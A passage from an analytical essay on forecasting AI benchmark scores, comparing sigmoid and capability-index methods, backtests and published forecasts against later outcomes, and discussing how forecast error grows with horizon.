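More importantly, these tests cover only levels of compute that both periods shared, so they measure drift over time and not extrapolation to higher compute. A boundary could hold from one quarter to the next and still have the wrong slope above the compute of the largest models used to fit it, which is the range most compute forecasts cover.

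The pattern across benchmarks suggests that drift is likely where training after pretraining has a lot of room to raise scores. The compute figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, which can raise scores without changing the compute figure. Models that had only been through pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so later training had much more room to raise scores on those two.

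Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best scores still fell below the old boundaries. MATH was again the main exception, and its boundary had risen mainly for models trained with a lot of compute. A forecaster who assumed that better methods raise all models' scores equally would have missed this too.

Model size was a much less stable guide than compute. In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the score the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data. Part of this rise probably reflects more compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more data.

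### Benchmarks on which small models score zero

All of these methods need some scores above the floor. On hard benchmarks, small models often solve almost nothing, and a sigmoid fitted to scores near zero can start rising almost anywhere. In an extreme case from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the AIME scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which got 12%.

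One method makes the benchmark gradually easier by giving the model more and more of a worked solution. The model sees either the beginning of the solution or the whole text with some words hidden. Small models that fail the original problems then start to solve some, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

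More help has roughly the same effect as a larger model, so one formula can cover both. With C as the logarithm of compute or of model size, and H as the amount of help, the predicted score is

max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where σ is the logistic function, L and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is a floor. The ratio β₂/β₁ gives the increase in C that has the same effect as one more unit of help. The forecaster fits the formula to small models at every level of help, then sets H to zero and C to the value for the large model.

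The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The version with a stronger model predicted this score to within 3 points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

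Van Adrichem and colleagues' choice of main examples probably makes both methods look more useful to a real forecaster than they are. They left out every combination of benchmark and model family in which all models scored zero, because predicting zero is trivial. But a forecaster who sees small models score zero doesn't know whether the next model will score zero too, and false alarms can occur only when it does. The paper reports the omitted combinations separately.

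Some of the accuracy also came from averaging. On Delphi, forecasts that used masked solutions were well below the actual score when they extrapolated beyond ten times the compute, and forecasts that used partial solutions were well above it. Their mean was accurate because the two errors largely cancelled, which may not happen elsewhere. Repeated training runs also reduced the mean error of the version with a stronger model, from 10.2 points with only the original runs to 3.3 with several runs at most levels of compute.

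Marin dealt with the same near-zero scores differently. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the team forecast the largest model's score by fitting the relationship between loss and score on other developers' models. This method doesn't need hints, but it assumes that models with the same loss have the same ability even if they were trained on different data, which Lourie and colleagues found unsafe. Using hints avoids that assumption but requires a verified worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect such solutions to become harder to obtain for benchmarks that models haven't already saturated.

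## Forecasts that go through a general capability score

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, and two-step methods try to use this to forecast a single benchmark. The forecaster first predicts a capability index, which combines many tests, by extending its linear trend against release date or the logarithm of training compute. The forecaster then uses a sigmoid to convert the predicted index into a score on that benchmark.

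### What the detour adds

Let x be the date or the logarithm of compute, z the index and y the benchmark score. The two steps are

z = cx + d and y = σ(ez + f),

where σ is the logistic function. Substituting the first into the second gives

y = σ(ecx + ed + f),

which is an ordinary sigmoid in x. A forecaster who fits a sigmoid directly to the benchmark's scores is choosing from exactly the same curves. So the detour can't capture a pattern that the direct method would miss. It can only give better estimates of the steepness and the midpoint.

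Forecasting through a general capability index may well work better than extrapolating a benchmark's own scores, because each step has more data. A new benchmark might have only eight frontier scores, most of them near the floor, while the index draws on every other benchmark and has a longer, less noisy history. The second step, which predicts the benchmark score from the index, can also use scores from small and old models, since it needs a range of abilities rather than a series of record scores. A forecaster can even use this method on a benchmark released last week, as long as it has scores from a good range of existing models.

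### Three ways to build an index

Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weights wᵢ, with squares that sum to 1, for which the weighted sum

z = Σ wᵢ(Bᵢ − mean of Bᵢ)

varies most between models, where Bᵢ is the score on benchmark i. This sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, PC-1 is close to a weighted average of all the scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 models and eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three components together for about 97%. PC-1 isn't tied to one test's ceiling, but it does stop rising once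 all the benchmarks in it have saturated.

An Elo rating comes from contests, as in chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. If the models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Ratings have no maximum, and almost every well-known model has one. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, and it measures what users like, which isn't always what a benchmark tests. In data that Pimpale and colleagues collected, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B have nearly the same rating (1190 and 1187), yet they score 39% and 54% on MMLU-Pro.

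The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It uses the formula σ(α(C − D)) from the discussion of straight lines, so a model scores 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. Epoch AI compares this to chess ratings, which can be given to both players and puzzles. The fit estimates capability, difficulty and the slope α together from the scores, without using dates or compute.

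This approach handles missing scores much better than principal component analysis does. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their table. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind Epoch AI's index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of their table was empty. Models scored on several benchmarks link the rest of the table together. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index combines 41 benchmarks. To keep uninformative results from dominating, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling.

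The slope determines how much an error in the first step changes the predicted score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the same difficulty for WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles), but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the frontier model's actual capability equals that difficulty and the forecast index is 4 points too high, the predicted score will be 8 percentage points too high on WeirdML and 20 too high on ARC-AGI.

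### Errors in the second step

Even a perfect forecast of the index would leave a sizeable error in the predicted benchmark scores. When Ho and colleagues cross-validated their formula, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points on a single score. Because the fit could use other scores from the same period, a real forecast through this index would probably do worse.

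Part of the error comes from specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues suggest that when these differences are large, it may be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores.

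Cybersecurity is a particular problem because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that adds 34. But a forecaster can't simply extend a line through a specialised index like this one, because Epoch AI scales all such indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

New benchmarks cause a different error. When most models score close to zero, the data lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. A forecast based on that estimate would predict that scores rise later than they actually do.

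The frontier score also tends to be higher than the sigmoid predicts, because the curve gives the average score of models at a given index, while the frontier score is the best of several. If five models have about the same index and their scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of them will be about 12 points above it on average. Five such close competitors are plausible, since Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress at the average rate. The bias shrinks near the ceiling, where scores have less room to scatter.

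### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues introduced the idea in order to study scaling without training any models. Comparing existing models by compute alone works badly because developers differ so much in efficiency. For example, Meta's OPT-66B and Llama 2 7B used similar amounts of compute but scored 27% and 44% on MMLU. Ruan and colleagues therefore assumed that each family of models has its own line,

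S = θ log C + ν,

where S is the list of principal components, C is training compute, and θ and ν depend on the family. All families then share one sigmoid from S to the score on a harder task. Within families that a developer had trained consistently, PC-1 did rise almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

Their main test fitted the sigmoid to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included word unscrambling, questions in Persian and two kinds of arithmetic. Earlier researchers had seen ability on all of these appear suddenly in large models. With data from so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Three principal components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute or model size did.

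Ruan and colleagues made some choices in this test after looking at the data. On the arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 weaker models already had near-perfect scores, so they cut the compute limit to a quarter to make the prediction harder. But the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact limit. When they varied it, the three components had a clearly lower overall error than the compute measures in seven of eight comparisons.

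They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two sets of tasks that require a model to take many actions in a row. After holding out the top tenth of models on each, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results from models that scored more than 10 points lower, and did the same for Claude 2 on AgentBench. Programming ability had a large weight in the fit. The extrapolation is impressive, but the held-out group was tiny.

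The paper's best evidence comes from predictions made in advance. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the curves. The curves predicted the suddenly appearing abilities well. They were somewhat off for grade-school mathematics problems when models answered without writing out their reasoning, but were still more accurate than predictions based on compute.

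All these tests cover only the second step. To predict GPT-4's score as an agent, the method needs GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks such as MMLU, so it can't be used to predict when a model that good will arrive. The main test also splits models by compute rather than date. Gemma 2B, from 2024, is used in the fit that predicts Llama 65B, from early 2023, so a forecaster in 2023 could not have made the same prediction.

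### The 2025 backtest

Pimpale and colleagues tested the full forecast, from date or compute to benchmark score. They compared six methods, predicting scores from each of the two inputs in three ways: directly, through Elo and through PC-1. Their data covered 38 open-weight models released between March 2023 and September 2024. All the scores came from one leaderboard. They used the same six benchmarks on which Zhang and colleagues tested their boundaries: IFEval, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro.

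Raw compute is a poor guide for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla scaling law.

They sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size and used an expanding window, which gave three tests, one on each group after the first. In the two-step methods, they fitted the line only to frontier models and the sigmoid to all models.

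A preliminary test gave each method the actual index values of the test models, so it again checked only the second step. Across all models, the RMSE was 6.8 percentage points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. These results agree with those of Ruan and colleagues, although they used three components, which they found to be the most reliable number.

The full test counted errors only on frontier models. The table gives the RMSE, with scores measured from 0 to 1.

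| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best methods both start from the release date and have errors of 0.08 to 0.10, so they typically miss by 8 to 10 percentage points. If one of them predicts 50%, a result of 40% or 60% would not be surprising. The best MMLU-Pro score in the sample rose from 41% to 56% between November 2023 and September 2024, so a miss of 8 to 10 points equals about six months of progress on that benchmark.

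Going through PC-1 cut the error of the date-based forecast by a third. Going through Elo cut it by a quarter, but made the compute-based forecast much worse. One old model, Databricks' Dolly 2.0, may partly explain this. It has the lowest compute in the sample, so it counts as a frontier model when compute is the input, and its Elo rating of 822 is 166 points below the next lowest. In the first group of models, a line through the frontier rises by about 180 Elo points for every tenfold increase in raw compute if Dolly is included, and by about 80 if it isn't. Dolly isn't a frontier model when date is the input, because an earlier model had a higher rating.

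### Whether to trust the ranking

The ranking of the six methods is not very reliable. When the scores are split by date, the three test groups contain only about two dozen frontier scores from eleven models, and four of those models account for more than half of the scores. With n independent errors, the standard error of an RMSE is roughly 1/√(2n) of its value, which is 14% for n = 24. But errors on the same model are probably correlated. If the 24 errors carry only as much information as five independent ones, the standard error is about a third of the RMSE, or nearly 3 points for the best method.

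That makes the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 meaningless. The gap between 0.082 and 0.125 is more suggestive, particularly since both methods were tested on the same outcomes, so some of the same luck affected both. Comparisons between date and compute are even weaker, because the two columns of the table probably cover partly different models. A frontier model by date is one that no earlier model beats, while a frontier model by compute is one that no model trained with less compute beats.

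None of the six methods is a "no change" forecast, which would have been a useful check. By a rough calculation from the published data, repeating the best score from the earlier groups would have missed the later frontier scores by between 6 and 10 points, depending on how one averages the errors and where the groups divide. The best of the six methods missed by 8.2 points, which is within that range, so the backtest doesn't establish that any of them beats a no-change forecast.

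"No change" does well here largely because little changed within each test window, some of which lasted only two months. The best GPQA score in the sample rose from 34% at the end of 2023 to just 38%, and the best MUSR score never rose after January 2024. Most of the error in the "no change" forecasts comes from two jumps between April and June 2024, when the best IFEval score went from 60% to 81% and the best MATH score from 7% to 38%. Over a year or more, "no change" would probably be much less accurate than the other methods, but this backtest contains no forecasts that long.

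The MATH scores look unreliable. Qwen1.5 110B scores 0%, while the smaller Qwen1.5 32B scores 7%. Most likely, the larger model gave its answers in a format the scoring program didn't recognise. The sigmoid in the second step uses all models, so scores like this pull its predictions down.

The results are also weak evidence about the models that most forecasts concern. The sample includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so "frontier" here means the best model with public weights. None of the 38 models is a reasoning model, so the backtest doesn't cover the trend break that came with reasoning models. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, lists this change in training as a limitation and adds that some of the team considered their own forecasts too conservative.

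Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which goes from date to Elo to benchmark, to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They chose it because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, and because Elo ratings are easier to find than complete sets of benchmark scores. But the backtest covered no agent benchmarks, and Elo can be badly misleading on those. When Pimpale and colleagues ran models on SWE-bench Verified with the same simple software, GPT-4o mini solved 8% of the tasks and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27%, although GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher Elo rating.

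## Published forecasts checked against later scores

The agent forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 are a harder test of their method than the backtest was. The researchers had to choose the curve, the ceiling and the benchmarks before seeing the results, and they had to use the scores as they stood at the time, including any errors.

Even when forecasts are published in advance, someone defending or attacking the method can choose afterwards which number to check. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the forecasters predicted 54% for models in their own simple agent software and 87% for agents whose builders had added better tools, more computing power or instructions written for the benchmark. The 87% forecast is the fair one to compare with a record score, because it was fitted to data that included the best results on public leaderboards. Published forecasts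 for the same year also tend to have correlated errors, as backtests do.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed people on what the best benchmark scores would be by 31 December 2025. More than 400 people answered. According to Epoch AI, most were fairly new to the field, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts with the curves from Pimpale and colleagues.

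| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Curve | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve and the survey forecasts were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, so averaging them would not have cancelled any of the errors. The curve was closer by 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and by 4 points on Cybench, while the survey was much closer on RE-Bench.

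The curve and the survey both beat a forecast of "no change", a baseline the backtest didn't include. Repeating the scores from the end of 2024 would have missed by 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, 47 on Cybench and 0.52 on RE-Bench. The advantage on SWE-bench Verified is small, since the curve missed by 6 points and the survey by 7. The size of this advantage depends on counting o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The record before that announcement was 55.0%.

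On the two benchmarks scored in percentages, the curve's RMSE was 12 points, compared with 9.5 for the same method in the backtest. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a difference, but a larger error would not be surprising, because the published forecasts were made almost a year ahead, much further than the backtest's shortest windows.

At least one of the conversions from Elo to benchmark score must have been off. Both percentage forecasts start from the same predicted Elo rating, and both sigmoids rise with it, so an error in the rating alone would have made both forecasts too high or both too low. The Cybench conversion is more likely to be the wrong one, because Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had put far less effort into tuning agents for Cybench than for SWE-bench Verified. A curve fitted to poorly tuned agents will predict scores that are too low if developers later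 start tuning them.

The RE-Bench comparison is an unfair test of the curve for a similar reason. Pimpale and colleagues had METR's scores for only eight models, and METR had made little effort to maximize those scores. They warned that 0.73 might be too conservative and gave no forecast for well-tuned agents. The outcome is also uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13 leaves out two of the seven tasks. The highest possible average on the other five ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

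The Cybench score is probably too low. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, but it later reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its grading had marked some successful answers as wrong. Correcting those grades would increase the error of both forecasts.

### Predicted dates

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and when agents would match the human experts' score of 1 on RE-Bench.

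| Milestone | Predicted date (95% interval) | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 (October 2025 – September 2027) | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 (April 2026 – April 2029) | February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 (August 2025 – May 2033) | By the end of 2025 |

The forecast date for SWE-bench Verified was only a month early, although the forecast score for January had been 6 points too high. Claude Opus 4.6 got 80.8% in February 2026, no better than the 2025 record, and Claude Mythos Preview got 93.9% two months later. A commenter in *claude mythos system card preview* called this a "huge discontinuous jump". In logits, the jump was about two and a half times as large as the whole gain from o3 to the end of 2025. The curve had predicted a steady climb, so much of the date's accuracy was luck.

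The jump also confirms that faulty tasks did not keep scores near 81% in 2025. Epoch AI had already doubted that explanation, partly because the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

The predicted date for reaching 90% on Cybench was ten months too late, and models reached that score before the 95% interval began. Anthropic reported an average score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and declared the benchmark saturated. But it had run only 37 of the 40 tasks, and the score would have been 86% if the model had failed the other three. In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic gave it. Neither result guarantees 90% on the full benchmark, but a model that rarely fails the tasks it is given is unlikely to fail all the others.

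The forecast date for RE-Bench was about a year too late. The actual date fell within the forecast interval, but that interval spans almost eight years, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method estimates uncertainty.

### How the survey's forecasters reasoned

The respondents' written reasons help explain why their Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its scores. Others expected developers to withhold high scores, since success on a hacking test would bring more scrutiny. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* mentions that the organisers didn't know about an evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute during the survey, so respondents may also have started from an outdated score.

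On SWE-bench Verified, several respondents were in effect fitting a sigmoid by eye, so their judgement was not really an alternative to curve-fitting. They thought that scores had entered the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach a ceiling of around 90%. They also pointed out that developers were optimising their models for this benchmark. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly right and had no firm explanation for why the forecasts missed.

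The survey's median also combines forecasts based on different information. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 after it. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that the later forecasts were generally more optimistic about progress. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%.

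The survey's fifth benchmark was OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The median forecast was that the record score would rise from 24.5% to 60%. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and then corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6 points to 13. The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

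Forecasters who expected faster progress weren't reliably more accurate. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, although she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project did well on Cybench, but each overestimated progress on their worst question, which was SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two. *AI 2027*, the same organisation's scenario, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to the organisation's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

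### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

Forecasters had done much worse a few years earlier. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group had helped create MATH and MMLU, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best scores in June 2022 to be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.6%. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that the forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

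One paper accounts for nearly all of the forecast's error on MATH. Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, on 29 June 2022, the day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, though the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had published Minerva two days later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 too low.

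The contest's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions, which may have made the MMLU forecast look more confident than the forecasters were. This limit can't explain the whole failure, because Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, worked without it and still gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would exceed 50.3% by 2026. On the contest's two vision benchmarks, the forecasts were somewhat too low for recognising actions in videos and somewhat too high for recognising images altered to fool the model.

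Simple extrapolation would have done no better than the forecasters on MATH. In August 2021 the benchmark had only one record score, 6.9%, so nobody could fit a trend over time. The trend with model size, 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, predicts about 10% for a model with Minerva's 540 billion parameters. Fitting a line to the logits of the scores instead gives 12%. Both are close to the forecasters' 12.7%, and both require knowing Minerva's size in advance.

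On MMLU, a compute curve might have done considerably worse. A line through the two largest versions of GPT-3 rises by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It predicts 48% for Chinchilla, which set the 67.6% record with less than twice GPT-3's compute. With this line, a forecaster who guessed that the largest model of 2022 would use eight times GPT-3's compute, as PaLM did, would have predicted 58%, almost the same as the Hypermind forecasters. The curves failed because training methods changed. Chinchilla used its compute more efficiently, and Minerva was trained on much more mathematics.

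Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the contest's forecasters. When they predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, he doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. In July 2022, after seeing Minerva's result, he published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result of 86.4%, from GPT-4, fell at the 66th. For MATH, he had estimated how many points larger models, more mathematical training data and better prompting might each add. He later judged this reasoning good but incomplete, because he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

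Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, and GPT-4's score was far outside their predicted range. A straight line would have been much more accurate. Extending the trend from GPT-3 to Chinchilla gives 87% for June 2023, and starting from UnifiedQA gives 83%. On MATH, however, a line through the only two records gives about 83%, which is 14 points too high, while Steinhardt's forecast was close. These lines are only backtests, but they show that whether a straight line beats human forecasters depends on the benchmark.

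### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, had 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on past questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. One of the questions was about QuALITY, a benchmark that tests reading comprehension on long texts.

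| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Some of them seem to have missed recent news. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, even though Minerva reached 50.3% at about that time. They raised their forecasts in a later round.

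The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, so the experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over to the other questions.

Across those 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a "no change" forecast or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but none that it beat trend extrapolation. This is weaker support for trend extrapolation than it seems, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, whereas "no change" would have been badly wrong on MATH and MMLU.

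Participants also forecast training costs, an input to compute-based forecasts. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, while Cotra predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. If their estimates were far too low, the groups would have predicted too little progress even with a perfect curve from compute to scores.

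### The 2026 forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index

In January 2026, Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of the year. She relied almost entirely on extending the recent trend. The best score was then 154, from Gemini 3 Pro, and had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 by September. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The forecast is therefore at least 5 points too low, or about four months of progress at the rate she assumed.

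Roughly 2 of those points come from the starting date. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so the line should have had more than thirteen months to rise by the end of 2026, not twelve. Most of the rest comes from the record rising 20 points in slightly less than a year, about a third faster than the earlier trend. Revisions to the index may also contribute, because it covered 37 benchmarks when Cotra made the forecast and now covers 41.

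Cotra also converted the index forecast into a score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. An index of 169 corresponded to about 85%, which she lowered to perhaps 80% because progress tends to slow near the ceiling. The original problems had a real ceiling of about 57%, so an 80% forecast could not have been right on them, however accurate the index forecast was.

Cotra had to judge which trend to extrapolate when she forecast METR's task time horizon for the end of 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, the doubling time since 2019 gives 16 hours, the one since 2024 gives 43, and the one for 2025 alone gives 54. She chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In March, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November estimate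 of up to 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast, but it comes from the new tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better.

Cotra's errors also changed direction. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, but her index forecast for 2026 was too low, so correcting for the earlier bias would have made the later forecast worse. She reviewed her other 2026 predictions that August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), and estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while organising events and making videos were roughly on schedule.

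## How forecast error grows with the forecast horizon

Most of the forecasts in the last section looked about a year ahead. How much their error would grow at longer horizons depends mainly on whether surprises fade or last.

### The error of an extended line

If a forecaster fits a straight line to n past values, the standard error of its prediction for a later date t* is

s · √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

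where s is the typical scatter of the values around the line, tᵢ are their dates and t̄ is the average date. The 1 stands for the scatter of the new value, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's level, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows with the forecast horizon.

The formula assumes values scatter independently around a fixed line, so a model that beats the trend has no effect on the models after it. AI progress probably doesn't work like that, because developers build on earlier models. The usual alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each step adds an average gain plus a random shock that is permanent.

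Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the errors for this case. The forecaster averages the gains over the last m steps and adds that average to the latest value once for each of the τ steps ahead. (Cotra's restart of METR's trend from the latest record follows the same logic.) If μ is the true average gain and μ̂ the estimate, the error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

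If each shock has variance K², the estimate μ̂ has variance K²/m. The error in μ̂ then adds τ²K²/m to the expected squared error and the future shocks add τK², for a total of K²(τ + τ²/m). The table compares this error for m = 6, which requires seven data points, with the fitted line's error for the same seven dates.

| Steps ahead (τ) | From shocks (τ) | From the slope (τ²/6) | Typical error, random walk | Typical error, fitted line |
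|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 K | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 K | 1.6 s |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 K | 2.0 s |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 6.0 K | 3.0 s |
| 24 | 24 | 96 | 11.0 K | 5.2 s |

The shocks and the slope contribute equally to the error at six steps, where the forecast horizon is as long as the history. Beyond that, the slope contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the forecast horizon rather than to its square root.

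Short series have another problem because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few values. Relative to that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.7 for m = 6 and 3 for m = 4.

### The test on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the logarithm of the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the last five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years, so shocks in successive years tended to add up. Adding one parameter for this made the formula fit the data at nearly every forecast horizon, although Farmer and Lafond chose its value to match the errors.

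They chose the technologies partly with hindsight. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster early in the record could not have known which ones to drop.

Forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate, up to the 16 years tested, as expected if the average rate of progress stays constant. In METR's series, however, the doubling time fitted to six years of data gave worse forecasts than the one fitted to little more than a year.

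Replacing time with a more causal input may not improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

Dividing the forecast error by the yearly rate of progress converts it into an error in time. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with K at 0.24. With six years of history, the simple formula gives a typical error of six months for a forecast one year ahead and about 17 months for one five years ahead. For computer memory (DRAM), whose costs fell by 0.45 a year with K at 0.38, the errors are 11 months and about 31 months. The formula ignores the way shocks reinforce each other, so these errors are probably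 too small.

### Errors in points and errors in dates

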